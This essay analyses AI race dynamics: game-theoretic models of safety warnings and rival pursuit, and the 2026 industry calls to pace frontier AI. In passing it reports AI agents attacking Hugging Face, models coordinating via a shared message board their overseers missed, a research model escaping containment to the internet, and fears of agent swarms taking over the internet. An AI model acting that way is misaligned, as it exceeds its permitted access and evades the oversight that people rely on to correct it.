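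OpenAI had roughly 10,000 agents working at once in the group that found the proof, but starting them on a mathematics problem is much easier than bringing forward the training of a new model. Nobody thought the proof was dangerous, whereas a safety warning gives a competitor reason both to hurry and to be careful. Ding tries to work out, using a model, which of these reasons has the stronger effect.

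### How a true warning can speed up a rival

In the model, one laboratory, the sender, tests its AI and may find proof of a dangerous capability. The sender can publish a warning or stay silent. If it publishes, defenders reduce the danger. A second laboratory, the rival, then decides whether to keep its planned pace or speed up.

The sender also knows whether it is advanced, meaning it has reached a milestone that the rival could still match by hurrying. The warning proves that the danger is real but does not show whether the sender has reached the milestone. The rival has to guess, knowing that advanced laboratories find dangerous capabilities more often.

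The values below keep the arithmetic simple. Ding's own example uses slightly different ones.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the test finds a danger | 0.2 |
| q | Chance that the sender is advanced if it has found a danger | 0.7 |
| q₀ | Chance that the sender is advanced if it has not | 0.05 |
| v_H, v_L | Value to the rival of speeding up if the sender is advanced, and if it is not | 10, 0 |
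| c | Rival's ordinary cost of speeding up | 2 |
| h | Extra cost to the rival of speeding up when the danger is real | 3 |
| u | How likely the rival must think it is that the sender is advanced before speeding up pays | 0.5 |
| b | Sender's benefit from publishing a warning | 1 or 2 |
| k | Sender's cost of preparing a warning, equally likely to be anything from 0 to C | C = 5 |
| K_H, K_L | Sender's loss if the rival speeds up, when the sender is advanced and when it is not | 2, 1 |
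| x | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | See below |

Once the rival knows that the danger is real, speeding up costs it 2 + 3 = 5. It gains 10 from speeding up if the sender is advanced and nothing otherwise, so it breaks even when it thinks there is a 50% chance that the sender is advanced. This break-even probability is u, and in general u = (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L).

Before any news, the rival puts that chance at 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 18%. The danger is still only a possibility, so the rival's break-even point is 26%. Since 18% is below that, it keeps to its planned pace. Now suppose an inspector publishes a dangerous finding chosen at random. The rival learns that hurrying is riskier, which raises its break-even point to 50%. But its estimate that the sender is advanced also rises, to 70%, and that is enough to make it speed up. If q were below u, the danger would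 outweigh the news about progress and no warning would cause pursuit.

Voluntary warnings are different because the sender chooses whether to publish. It publishes only if the benefit, b, outweighs the effort of preparing the warning, k, plus the expected loss from pursuit. An advanced sender therefore publishes when k is below b − 2x, and any other sender when k is below b − x.

When b = 2, if the rival never sped up, 40% of advanced laboratories and 40% of the others would publish their dangerous findings. The rival would then think that 70% of warnings came from advanced laboratories, and it would want to speed up. If the rival always sped up, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 by publishing and gain only 2 minus its costs, so it would stay silent. Every warning would then come from a laboratory that was not advanced, and the rival would have no reason to speed up.

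The only stable result lies between these. The rival speeds up just often enough to keep some advanced laboratories quiet, so that half of all warnings come from advanced laboratories and the rival gains nothing on average by changing its behaviour. With these numbers that requires 0.7(b − 2x) = 0.3(b − x), which gives x = b/2.75. Ding calls the 2.75 b†, and the general formula is

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

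When b reaches b†, the sender gains so much from publishing that the rival speeds up after every warning.

| | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that publish a dangerous finding | 5.5% | 10.9% |
| Other laboratories that publish one | 12.7% | 25.5% |
| Rival's belief, after a warning, that the sender is advanced | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 36% | 73% |
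| Share of all dangerous findings that end in pursuit | 2.8% | 11.1% |

Doubling the benefit of publishing doubles the number of warnings. It also doubles the chance that each one causes pursuit, so total pursuit quadruples. A government that doubled the benefit by paying laboratories to report dangers would find this hard to notice, because it would see twice as many warnings, all true and from the same mix of laboratories as before. The rival's belief about who was ahead would also be unchanged. That belief stays at exactly 50% only if the rival has a single break-even point that everyone knows. If rivals' costs vary, the belief rises a little with b, but warnings and pursuit still increase together.

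Advanced laboratories warn the public less often because they have more to lose. At b = 2, if two laboratories have the same evidence and would each have to spend 1 on preparing a warning, the advanced one keeps quiet and the other publishes. A law that made every laboratory publish every dangerous finding would end this silence, but it would also restore the rival's 70% estimate and make pursuit certain.

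At b = 1, another possible outcome is that nobody publishes anything, because each laboratory expects its rival to treat any warning as proof of a lead. Ding argues that this silence would probably not last, since a laboratory without a lead would gain the most by breaking it.

### When warnings still make accidents less likely

To judge the effect on safety, Ding assumes that an accident would hurt both laboratories. Let σ be how much defenders reduce the chance of an accident after a warning, and d₁ how much pursuit increases it. A warning lowers the risk on average if σ is greater than d₁x.

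In Ding's example, σ is 3 percentage points and d₁ is 4, so warnings help as long as the chance of pursuit is below 75%. For the values in the table above, warnings clearly reduce the risk at b = 1, barely reduce it at b = 2, and increase it at b = 2.5, where the chance of pursuit is 91%.

The sender's benefit, b, consists of its own interest in avoiding an accident and any outside reward, such as a subsidy, legal protection or good publicity. Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model. A laboratory that gains only from preventing an accident will not spend resources preparing a warning, and risk losing its lead, unless it expects the warning to make an accident less likely overall.

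Outside rewards remove that guarantee, but they can still do some good. A laboratory ignores the harm an accident would do to everyone else, so it publishes too little. If the sender in the example would lose 25 in an accident, b is 0.75 from its own interest alone, and the safest value of b is about 1.03. A small reward would help, but one that pushed b above about 2.06 would make warnings worse than silence.

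This gives Altman's complaint more weight than it first seems to have. If Anthropic expected the Mythos announcement to attract customers and investors, its willingness to publish would not show that the benefits to defenders outweighed the effect on the race, even if every vulnerability in the announcement was real. The benefits may still have outweighed that effect, and the thousands of flaws that defenders found suggest that the benefits were large.

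### What a confidential channel changes

A laboratory could also tell defenders about a danger without telling its rival. If laboratories reported only in this way, and nothing leaked, there would be no pursuit. But a private message reaches fewer defenders, and organisations that never hear of the danger will not prepare for it.

Ding finds that offering both confidential and public channels can work better than public warnings alone. Suppose a confidential report reduces the chance of an accident by 2.2 percentage points instead of 3. With the numbers above and the same outside reward, the report is worth 1.8 to the sender, compared with 2 for a public warning. An advanced laboratory will go public only if the extra 0.2 is at least as large as its expected loss from pursuit, which is 2 times the chance of pursuit. The chance of pursuit after a public warning therefore settles at 10%, down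 from 73%.

Laboratories also report more of their dangerous findings. Advanced laboratories report 36%, up from 11%, and make just over half of those reports in confidence. Other laboratories report 38%, up from 25%, all of them publicly. The rival still thinks that half of public warnings come from advanced laboratories. If advanced laboratories made all their reports in confidence, the rival would stop reacting to public warnings, and those laboratories would no longer have a reason to keep their reports private. In Ding's own example, adding the confidential channel makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times larger.

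Project Glasswing combined private reports about particular flaws with a public announcement, but it differed from the model in two ways. Google could use Mythos Preview as a partner, so the private channel was not hidden from every rival. Anthropic also published test scores, so OpenAI could read about its progress directly. The model leaves out such scores to isolate what a rival can infer from a warning alone. Anthropic could have given defenders most of what they needed without publishing the scores, although some organisations might then have taken the warning less seriously.

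The result also holds only if the rival can catch up. If the sender's lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival.

### Warnings that rivals do not believe

Ding assumes that nobody doubts the danger, because the warning comes with proof. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, instead starts from the problem that competitors may suspect a laboratory of exaggerating a risk to slow them down.

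In this model, two laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to carry out an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. For fear of falling behind, each may demand so much evidence of danger that it never acts, so even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. The paper's term for this is a "hysteresis trap", after the tendency of some systems to stay in one state even when conditions change.

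The other main result is that when a laboratory shows only its most alarming findings, hoping to strengthen its warning, its rival can come to trust all shared evidence less.

A simple calculation, separate from the paper's model, shows why. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious danger, and that an honest laboratory would report alarming results 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After an alarming report, the rival should raise its estimate to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. But if the rival suspects that the laboratory picks its worst results, and could produce an alarming report 60% of the time even if there were no danger, the same report should raise its estimate to only 27%. A rival that needs to be 50% sure before funding a safety project would fund it only in the first case.

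This hurts an honest sender as much as a dishonest one, because the rival is reacting to what the sender could have done. More frightening language will not help. According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

The Mythos warning was unusually easy to verify, because the people who maintain a program can check whether a reported flaw exists, and a government institute had tested the model. Convincing a competitor that a model was scheming, meaning that it secretly pursued its own aims while appearing to cooperate, would be much harder. The evidence might come from experiments inside one company, on a model that nobody else could use. The paper offers a way to score early warnings that draws on a published safety case for scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, in this case from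 scheming.

### Believed, disbelieved, or half believed

The two models describe opposite ways a warning can fail. In Ding's model, the rival believes the warning, concludes that it may be falling behind and speeds up. In the early-warning model, the rival does not believe the warning and carries on as before, so the sender has spent money and revealed evidence without getting the rival to hold back.

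Fixing one of these problems can worsen the other. Better evidence makes a warning more believable, but it may also make the sender's progress more obvious. A rival close to verifying a dangerous capability for itself is probably also close to having it, which makes it the rival most able to catch up. An outside evaluator might reduce both problems by confirming that a danger exists without revealing which company found it, but with only a few frontier developers, the others might guess which one it was.

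Neither model covers a rival that accepts that the sender has made progress but dismisses the danger as advertising. In Ding's terms, h would fall to zero, and the rival would need to be only 20% sure that the sender was advanced before speeding up. The chance of pursuit after a warning would then rise from 36% to 47% at b = 1, and from 73% to 94% at b = 2. So it may be worse if a rival calls a warning marketing than if it ignores it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have reacted this way in April. Whatever Altman thought of Anthropic's presentation, OpenAI restricted access to its own most permissive cyber models.

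Fear of the danger can make a rival speed up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the effect of a limited disaster caused by AI, which is a much stronger warning than an announcement. In the model, the disaster does little to slow a winner-takes-all race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for harm. It speeds up the race if each developer trusts itself more than its rivals to handle the technology. OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly about Google in 2015.

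Anthropic's rivals had little reason to suspect that its April warning was a trick to slow them down, because it did not ask them to slow down. Anthropic asked other AI companies to help set security standards, and by 9 June it was widely releasing a version of the model that blocked cybersecurity tasks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Rivals have more reason to be suspicious when a company that may be ahead asks everyone to go more slowly, as Dario Amodei did in September.

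## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the calls to slow the AI race came from the people running it. Their rivals already knew about the race and had read many warnings about where it might lead. If publicity is redundant among racers, these statements should not have changed what the racers did. This makes the statements the closest test of that argument so far.

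### From a staff letter to four chief executives

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that has since reached 1,171 signatures. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. They add that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

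Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The heads of the leading companies had not signed the 2023 pause letter, but that letter asked them to stop immediately, whereas this statement asks for tools and commits companies to nothing until someone builds them.

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He wanted companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Both were speaking for themselves, but rivals could now read an OpenAI employee's public statement that nobody in the race would stop alone.

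Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which made the question much less hypothetical. Mowshowitz describes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* how the debate changed in August as details came out. For months, OpenAI had been training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and it noticed this only after the break-in. It responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

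On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called a generational leap. Three days later its chief scientist, Pachocki, published an essay saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. He hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in *Pacing consensus*, Sloan, 2026).

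On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

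In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents pursued a goal fanatically. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

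He did not propose to stop training. Pacing, as he uses the word, means that companies take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He thought that even an extra year or two, spent on alignment research, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. The evaluators check safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
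2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Four men who had competed for years, one of whom had sued another, endorsed the same idea within nine hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" at about 11 a.m., and Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct but said the details needed work.

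### What their rivals had not known

All four already knew about the race, and OpenAI knew more about the Hugging Face attack than Amodei did. The calls added information about what each of them wanted, which nobody could have learned from data centres or product releases.

Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most of the others hold a different one. For example, students who are all lost in a lecture may keep quiet because nobody else has asked a question. Each knows that she is quiet out of embarrassment, but assumes the others are quiet because they understand.

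AI companies could easily fall into this. A chief executive who sees three rivals building as fast as they can may conclude that they want to race, and they may conclude the same about him when they look at his data centres. This is a worse position than the earlier trust dilemma, in which the companies had read each other correctly. But because each company is wrong about what the others want, they can learn something even from a plain statement of preference.

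It is hard to say how wrong they were, because two of the four, Hassabis and Amodei, had already given their views. When asked at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Hassabis answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Amodei also thought a slower pace would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. He had also signed the staff statement by September. The September replies were therefore most informative about Altman and Musk.

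Musk's reply deserves less weight because his rivals had already seen him call for restraint and then race anyway. Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 pause letter.

Competitive pressure may instead explain the years of silence. Leahy and Gabe, in a forum post attacking dishonesty in the field, claim that many heads of AI companies say privately that progress should stop in a saner world, but won't say it publicly because that would hurt their ability to compete. If they are right, the leaders may have known one another's views quite well but kept quiet because a company that admits it would rather not build its product may find it harder to raise money and hire people. One honest statement can correct the mistaken beliefs behind pluralistic ignorance, but if leaders fear a competitive disadvantage, a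 statement helps only when several of them make it together, so that none stands out. The quick succession of replies on 12 September fits either explanation.

### The promise that protesters wanted

For a year before Amodei's essay, campaigners had been trying to get chief executives to make a specific promise. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. The magazine Dazed reported that he wanted Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies in the West and China did the same. Many people mistakenly thought he was demanding an immediate halt.

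In July 2026 Trazzi helped organise a march on the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to make much the same demand. He expected about 200 people from 13 groups, roughly half of them worried about AI taking over and half opposed to data centres. Sloan, a novelist who joined a "Stop the AI Race" march in the city, said he would not have turned out for a general protest against AI, but came because the marchers wanted something specific that the companies could conceivably agree to.

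No company had made such a conditional promise in 2023 either, although an honest company would risk almost nothing by making one. A company that secretly wants to win would risk more, because its rivals might accept and send in auditors. The promise is therefore most informative if it specifies who would do the auditing.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post from May 2026, applies the same idea to staff. It proposes a pledge to walk away from AI work, which would take effect only once a set number of employees at every frontier developer had signed, so that nobody would have to resign first and hope that others followed. The post suggests starting with a survey to find out whether employees would sign any version of the pledge.

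The endorsements of 12 September fell short of such a promise. "Dario is right" does not commit Musk to stop if the others stop, and Amodei's binding commitment covered evaluators rather than speed. In *An easy coordination problem*, a forum writer wonders why four men who say they fear catastrophe, and who could talk to one another at any time, don't agree to pause. Amodei's essay contains part of the answer, since he thinks companies cannot lawfully arrange some kinds of slowdown among themselves. A fifth company also matters, because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown within days, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

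### What the companies gave up

The supportive posts were not binding. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told people to watch the lobbyists instead, pointing out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. People who abandon a public position do lose some credibility, and Altman may regret having written that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". But he never said what would count as recklessness, so he can defend many decisions as consistent with that statement.

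Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups, which makes his sincerity easier to believe, but his resignation wasn't evidence of what Anthropic would do.

The embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have desks, access badges and company laptops, are a better signal from the companies themselves, because a company with something to hide has more to lose from inspection. Within four days of Amodei's essay, OpenAI also committed to hosting such evaluators, and Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November.

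Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, doubts that placing evaluators inside AI companies will work. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) disputes Amodei's comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. He argues that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are ruinous, whereas an evaluator at Anthropic would have no such law or fines to rely on. Entry-level jobs there can pay around $400,000, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one, and an evaluator on the same salary would depend on money from people invested in the company. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

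He also quotes another critic's complaint that Anthropic can take away any authority METR, the evaluator Amodei names, has over it. This is a strong objection to relying on evaluators as regulators, but a weaker one to using them as a signal, because a company that threw them out would alert everyone that something had changed. The greater danger, which Karpf describes, is that the evaluators stay and gradually stop objecting.

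OpenAI lost some access to money by postponing its public share offering, though clearly not all of it. Altman told Fortune that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. By the end of September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It may also have been a bad time to sell shares in a company whose agents had just been caught hacking. Karpf noted that Amodei had not been worried enough to delay Anthropic's own offering.

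If OpenAI's account is accurate, its training pause is the only response in which a company slowed its frontier AI work. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it did so after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will stop when it finds a fault in its own containment, but much weaker evidence that it would stop because everyone else had agreed to, which is what rivals need to know. OpenAI also kept launching products during the pause. On 29 September it presented several more independent AI products, including a personal assistant.

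On the same day, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and one page long (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

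A company can sign the accord without wanting to slow down. Meta signed two weeks after Zuckerberg had argued against a coordinated slowdown, and Nvidia makes its money by selling chips to the racers. The accord may still improve safety, but a developer's signature does not help others predict whether it would hold back.

Trump's government also took steps in September towards a hotline on which the United States and China could report AI incidents to each other. The hotline would not restrain either country, and each government could choose what to report. It would be useful after an accident, when one government might otherwise mistake the other's runaway agents for an attack.

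In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. Until then, Anthropic can drop them more easily than a rival would like.

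Amodei defends this approach with an idea he calls the race to the top, in which a company's good practices attract staff and so put pressure on competitors. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but warns that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise whatever they think it wants to hear, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about. His main objection is that Anthropic pulls its rivals towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. As Amodei admits, the race to the top works best for the leading company, and staying in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz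 thinks the better practices are not worth the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's own woefully inadequate. He supports much of the proposed law, and agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter rules and that AI companies should stay liable for harm.

### The objection from Washington and the reply from Beijing

Four days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's answer to calls for a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He said if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. After the essay, Trump told reporters the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

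Late on the evening of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was a stunt for the coming elections or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules designed to protect the companies that asked for them.

Sacks's request for a costly signal was reasonable. But an honest company would fail his test as well as a dishonest one, because in a trust dilemma neither wants to slow down alone. A fairer dare would have been to make the conditional promise the marchers wanted. Karpf, who shares almost none of Sacks's politics, also suspects that Amodei's proposals suit Anthropic, because they would require every company to adopt practices Anthropic already has. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks it would be a mistake to let any AI company design its own regulation.

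In the essay, Amodei had tried to answer the objection about China. He accepted that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. With a nine-month lead, for instance, American companies could spend up to nine months on extra safety work. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. In November he urged the United States to keep its export controls while seeking cooperation.

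This could reassure American readers, but Chinese officials read the same essay as describing a slowdown that would last only as long as the United States stayed ahead. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Beijing compared the calls to something out of a Cold War playbook.

Publicity did harm here, since a private approach to Beijing would not have needed to reassure American hawks. The harm does not seem to have lasted, as the two governments were working on the incident hotline by the end of the month. Either Chinese officials were less offended by the essay than they said, or they were willing to cooperate on accidents whatever Amodei thought of them.

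John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar that he had suspected the calls for a slowdown were a performance, but then realised that it hardly mattered whether they were. Both governments are determined to keep going, so restrictions that only some companies or one country adopted would be hard to maintain.

### Whether anyone slowed down

The companies kept releasing better models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra nine days before Amodei's essay. By 17 November outside testers had an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The research group Epoch AI published results for both that day in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Eadicicco's report that Anthropic has paused general release of new advanced models is some evidence of a slowdown, though a company can hold back a finished model while it trains the next one at full speed.

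The best measure of the overall pace is METR's estimate of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November, found that time horizons on METR's mainly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. That is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This comparison is rough because the two figures rest on different sets of tasks, but it shows no sign of a slowdown.

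METR's report came out ten weeks after Amodei's essay, too soon to show much sign of a slowdown. If every company had halved its pace on the day the essay came out, time horizons would have grown by about 24% over those ten weeks instead of 55%, and the best model's would have reached about 22 hours instead of 27. METR would have struggled to distinguish the two, because it had only a few new models to test and a wide margin of error on each. Companies had also done much of the work on the autumn's models before September.

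OpenAI's pause was smaller still. It lasted eleven days, about a tenth of METR's doubling time, so even if it had stopped all progress at OpenAI, it would have set the company's models back only about 7%.

Altman's definition makes the question harder to settle. He wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs. A company could meet that standard while its models improved faster every month, as long as they would have improved faster still without the extra precautions. Nobody outside the company can measure that difference, and its staff could only estimate it.

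The sums involved suggest that investors did not expect much restraint. Besides OpenAI's $30 billion, there was Anthropic's leaked prospectus, which described a route to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Although a careful company also needs money, since monitoring takes computing power, people don't usually pay that much for a company they expect to hold back its main product.

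Li Gan's November paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks what the White House accord should be expected to do. In the model, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Gan measures this by the fall in cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk of catastrophe over the whole period. Laboratories deciding together would accept the delay if it reduced this total by at least r, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A laboratory in a race demands at least

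Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of laboratories, π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner, and κ is how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning. Gan uses three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5. The first term is 0.75%, higher than r because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds. The second term is 7.5%. A racing laboratory therefore requires each month of delay to remove about 8.3% of the danger, 33 times what the three would require if they decided together.

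The accord's four layers do not change any of these numbers, because the accord does not limit speed or impose penalties. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. The table compares the model's outcomes under several policies.

| Policy | Share of computing power the racing laboratories use for research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| All three raise safety from 5% to 25% of computing power | 75% | 54% |
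| One cuts research to 10%, and the other two race | 46% | 68% |
| A rule holds all three to 10% | None are racing | 52% |

When safety improves, racing becomes less dangerous, so the laboratories do more of it. For example, audits that made safety research a quarter more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if no laboratory changed speed, but only to 66% once the laboratories sped up in response.

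At these values, voluntary restraint by one company achieves 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every company. That is disappointing for anyone hoping Anthropic could lead by example, although its rivals do slow down slightly. If the prize for winning were smaller, they might speed up in response to a little restraint.

The results in the table favour the accord more than Gan's conclusion suggests. Raising safety to 25% of computing power reduces the risk almost as much as limiting research to 10%, even though the laboratories race harder. But the accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety work. The result also depends on the starting risk. When Gan lowers it from 75% to 25%, a racing laboratory requires about 7 times as much benefit from a month's delay as the group would, instead of 33 times.

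In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one research share and keeps it, so it cannot reward a rival for holding back. Audits could matter more in a race where laboratories can do this. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, so auditors already inside every company would be useful if the companies, or Congress, later agreed on a speed limit. The auditors would have to report how fast each company was moving, but the accord does not oblige anyone to publish the auditors' findings. The speed limit in Amodei's November outline is closer to the remedy implied by Gan's model, provided a law applied it to every company.

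### How much of this the statements caused

The summer's events explain much of what happened in the autumn, including the statements. Amodei wrote that he had been convinced by two developments in the technology, AI's growing part in its own improvement and the Hugging Face attack. Martin adds an Anthropic report on people who had tried to use Claude for research that could help them build bioweapons, and the slow build-up of scientists' warnings and ordinary people's own experience with AI.

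OpenAI was moving towards a slower pace before Amodei published. Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion there "in recent weeks", according to *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow* (Gupta, 2026). Days before the essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had promised to support international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop. Altman gave the interview about the share offering on the Friday, the day before the essay came out, so the essay cannot have caused the delay unless he knew it was coming.

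Both of OpenAI's pauses followed security failures. The partial pause in August came after its agents attacked Hugging Face and before any of the September statements. OpenAI attributed the longer pause to a separate containment failure. The July letter might have made a pause easier to propose inside OpenAI, since the company's chief scientist and chief research officer had both signed it. But there is no evidence that it did, and the attack was reason enough to pause.

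Congress was also alarmed before Amodei wrote. Less than two months before the midterm elections, legislators were already begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Coxon's resignation probably did more to cause this alarm than the carefully worded July statement. Berkowitz suggests that the political pressure then helped produce the chief executives' agreement, because publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Embedded evaluators look mild compared with Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal at the time to make the most advanced AI illegal.

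The commitment on evaluators is the best candidate for a change caused by a public statement. Amodei made a specific offer and asked others to match it, and OpenAI did so within four days. Refusing would have been awkward for OpenAI because it had just publicly agreed with the essay. Even here, the Hugging Face attack had already made this step easier, because METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had investigated it. The accord signed later that month also included outside evaluators, but an administration that wanted a light-touch agreement could have included them without Amodei's proposal.

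The four leaders could agree quickly partly because Amodei's essay gave his rivals a text they could endorse in a sentence. Pachocki had called for voluntary slowdowns six days earlier without getting this response, perhaps because he did not run a company and had no plan with numbered steps. Amodei's essay did not specify a speed, date or threshold, so when each leader said he favoured pacing, the others still did not know how much slower he was prepared to go.
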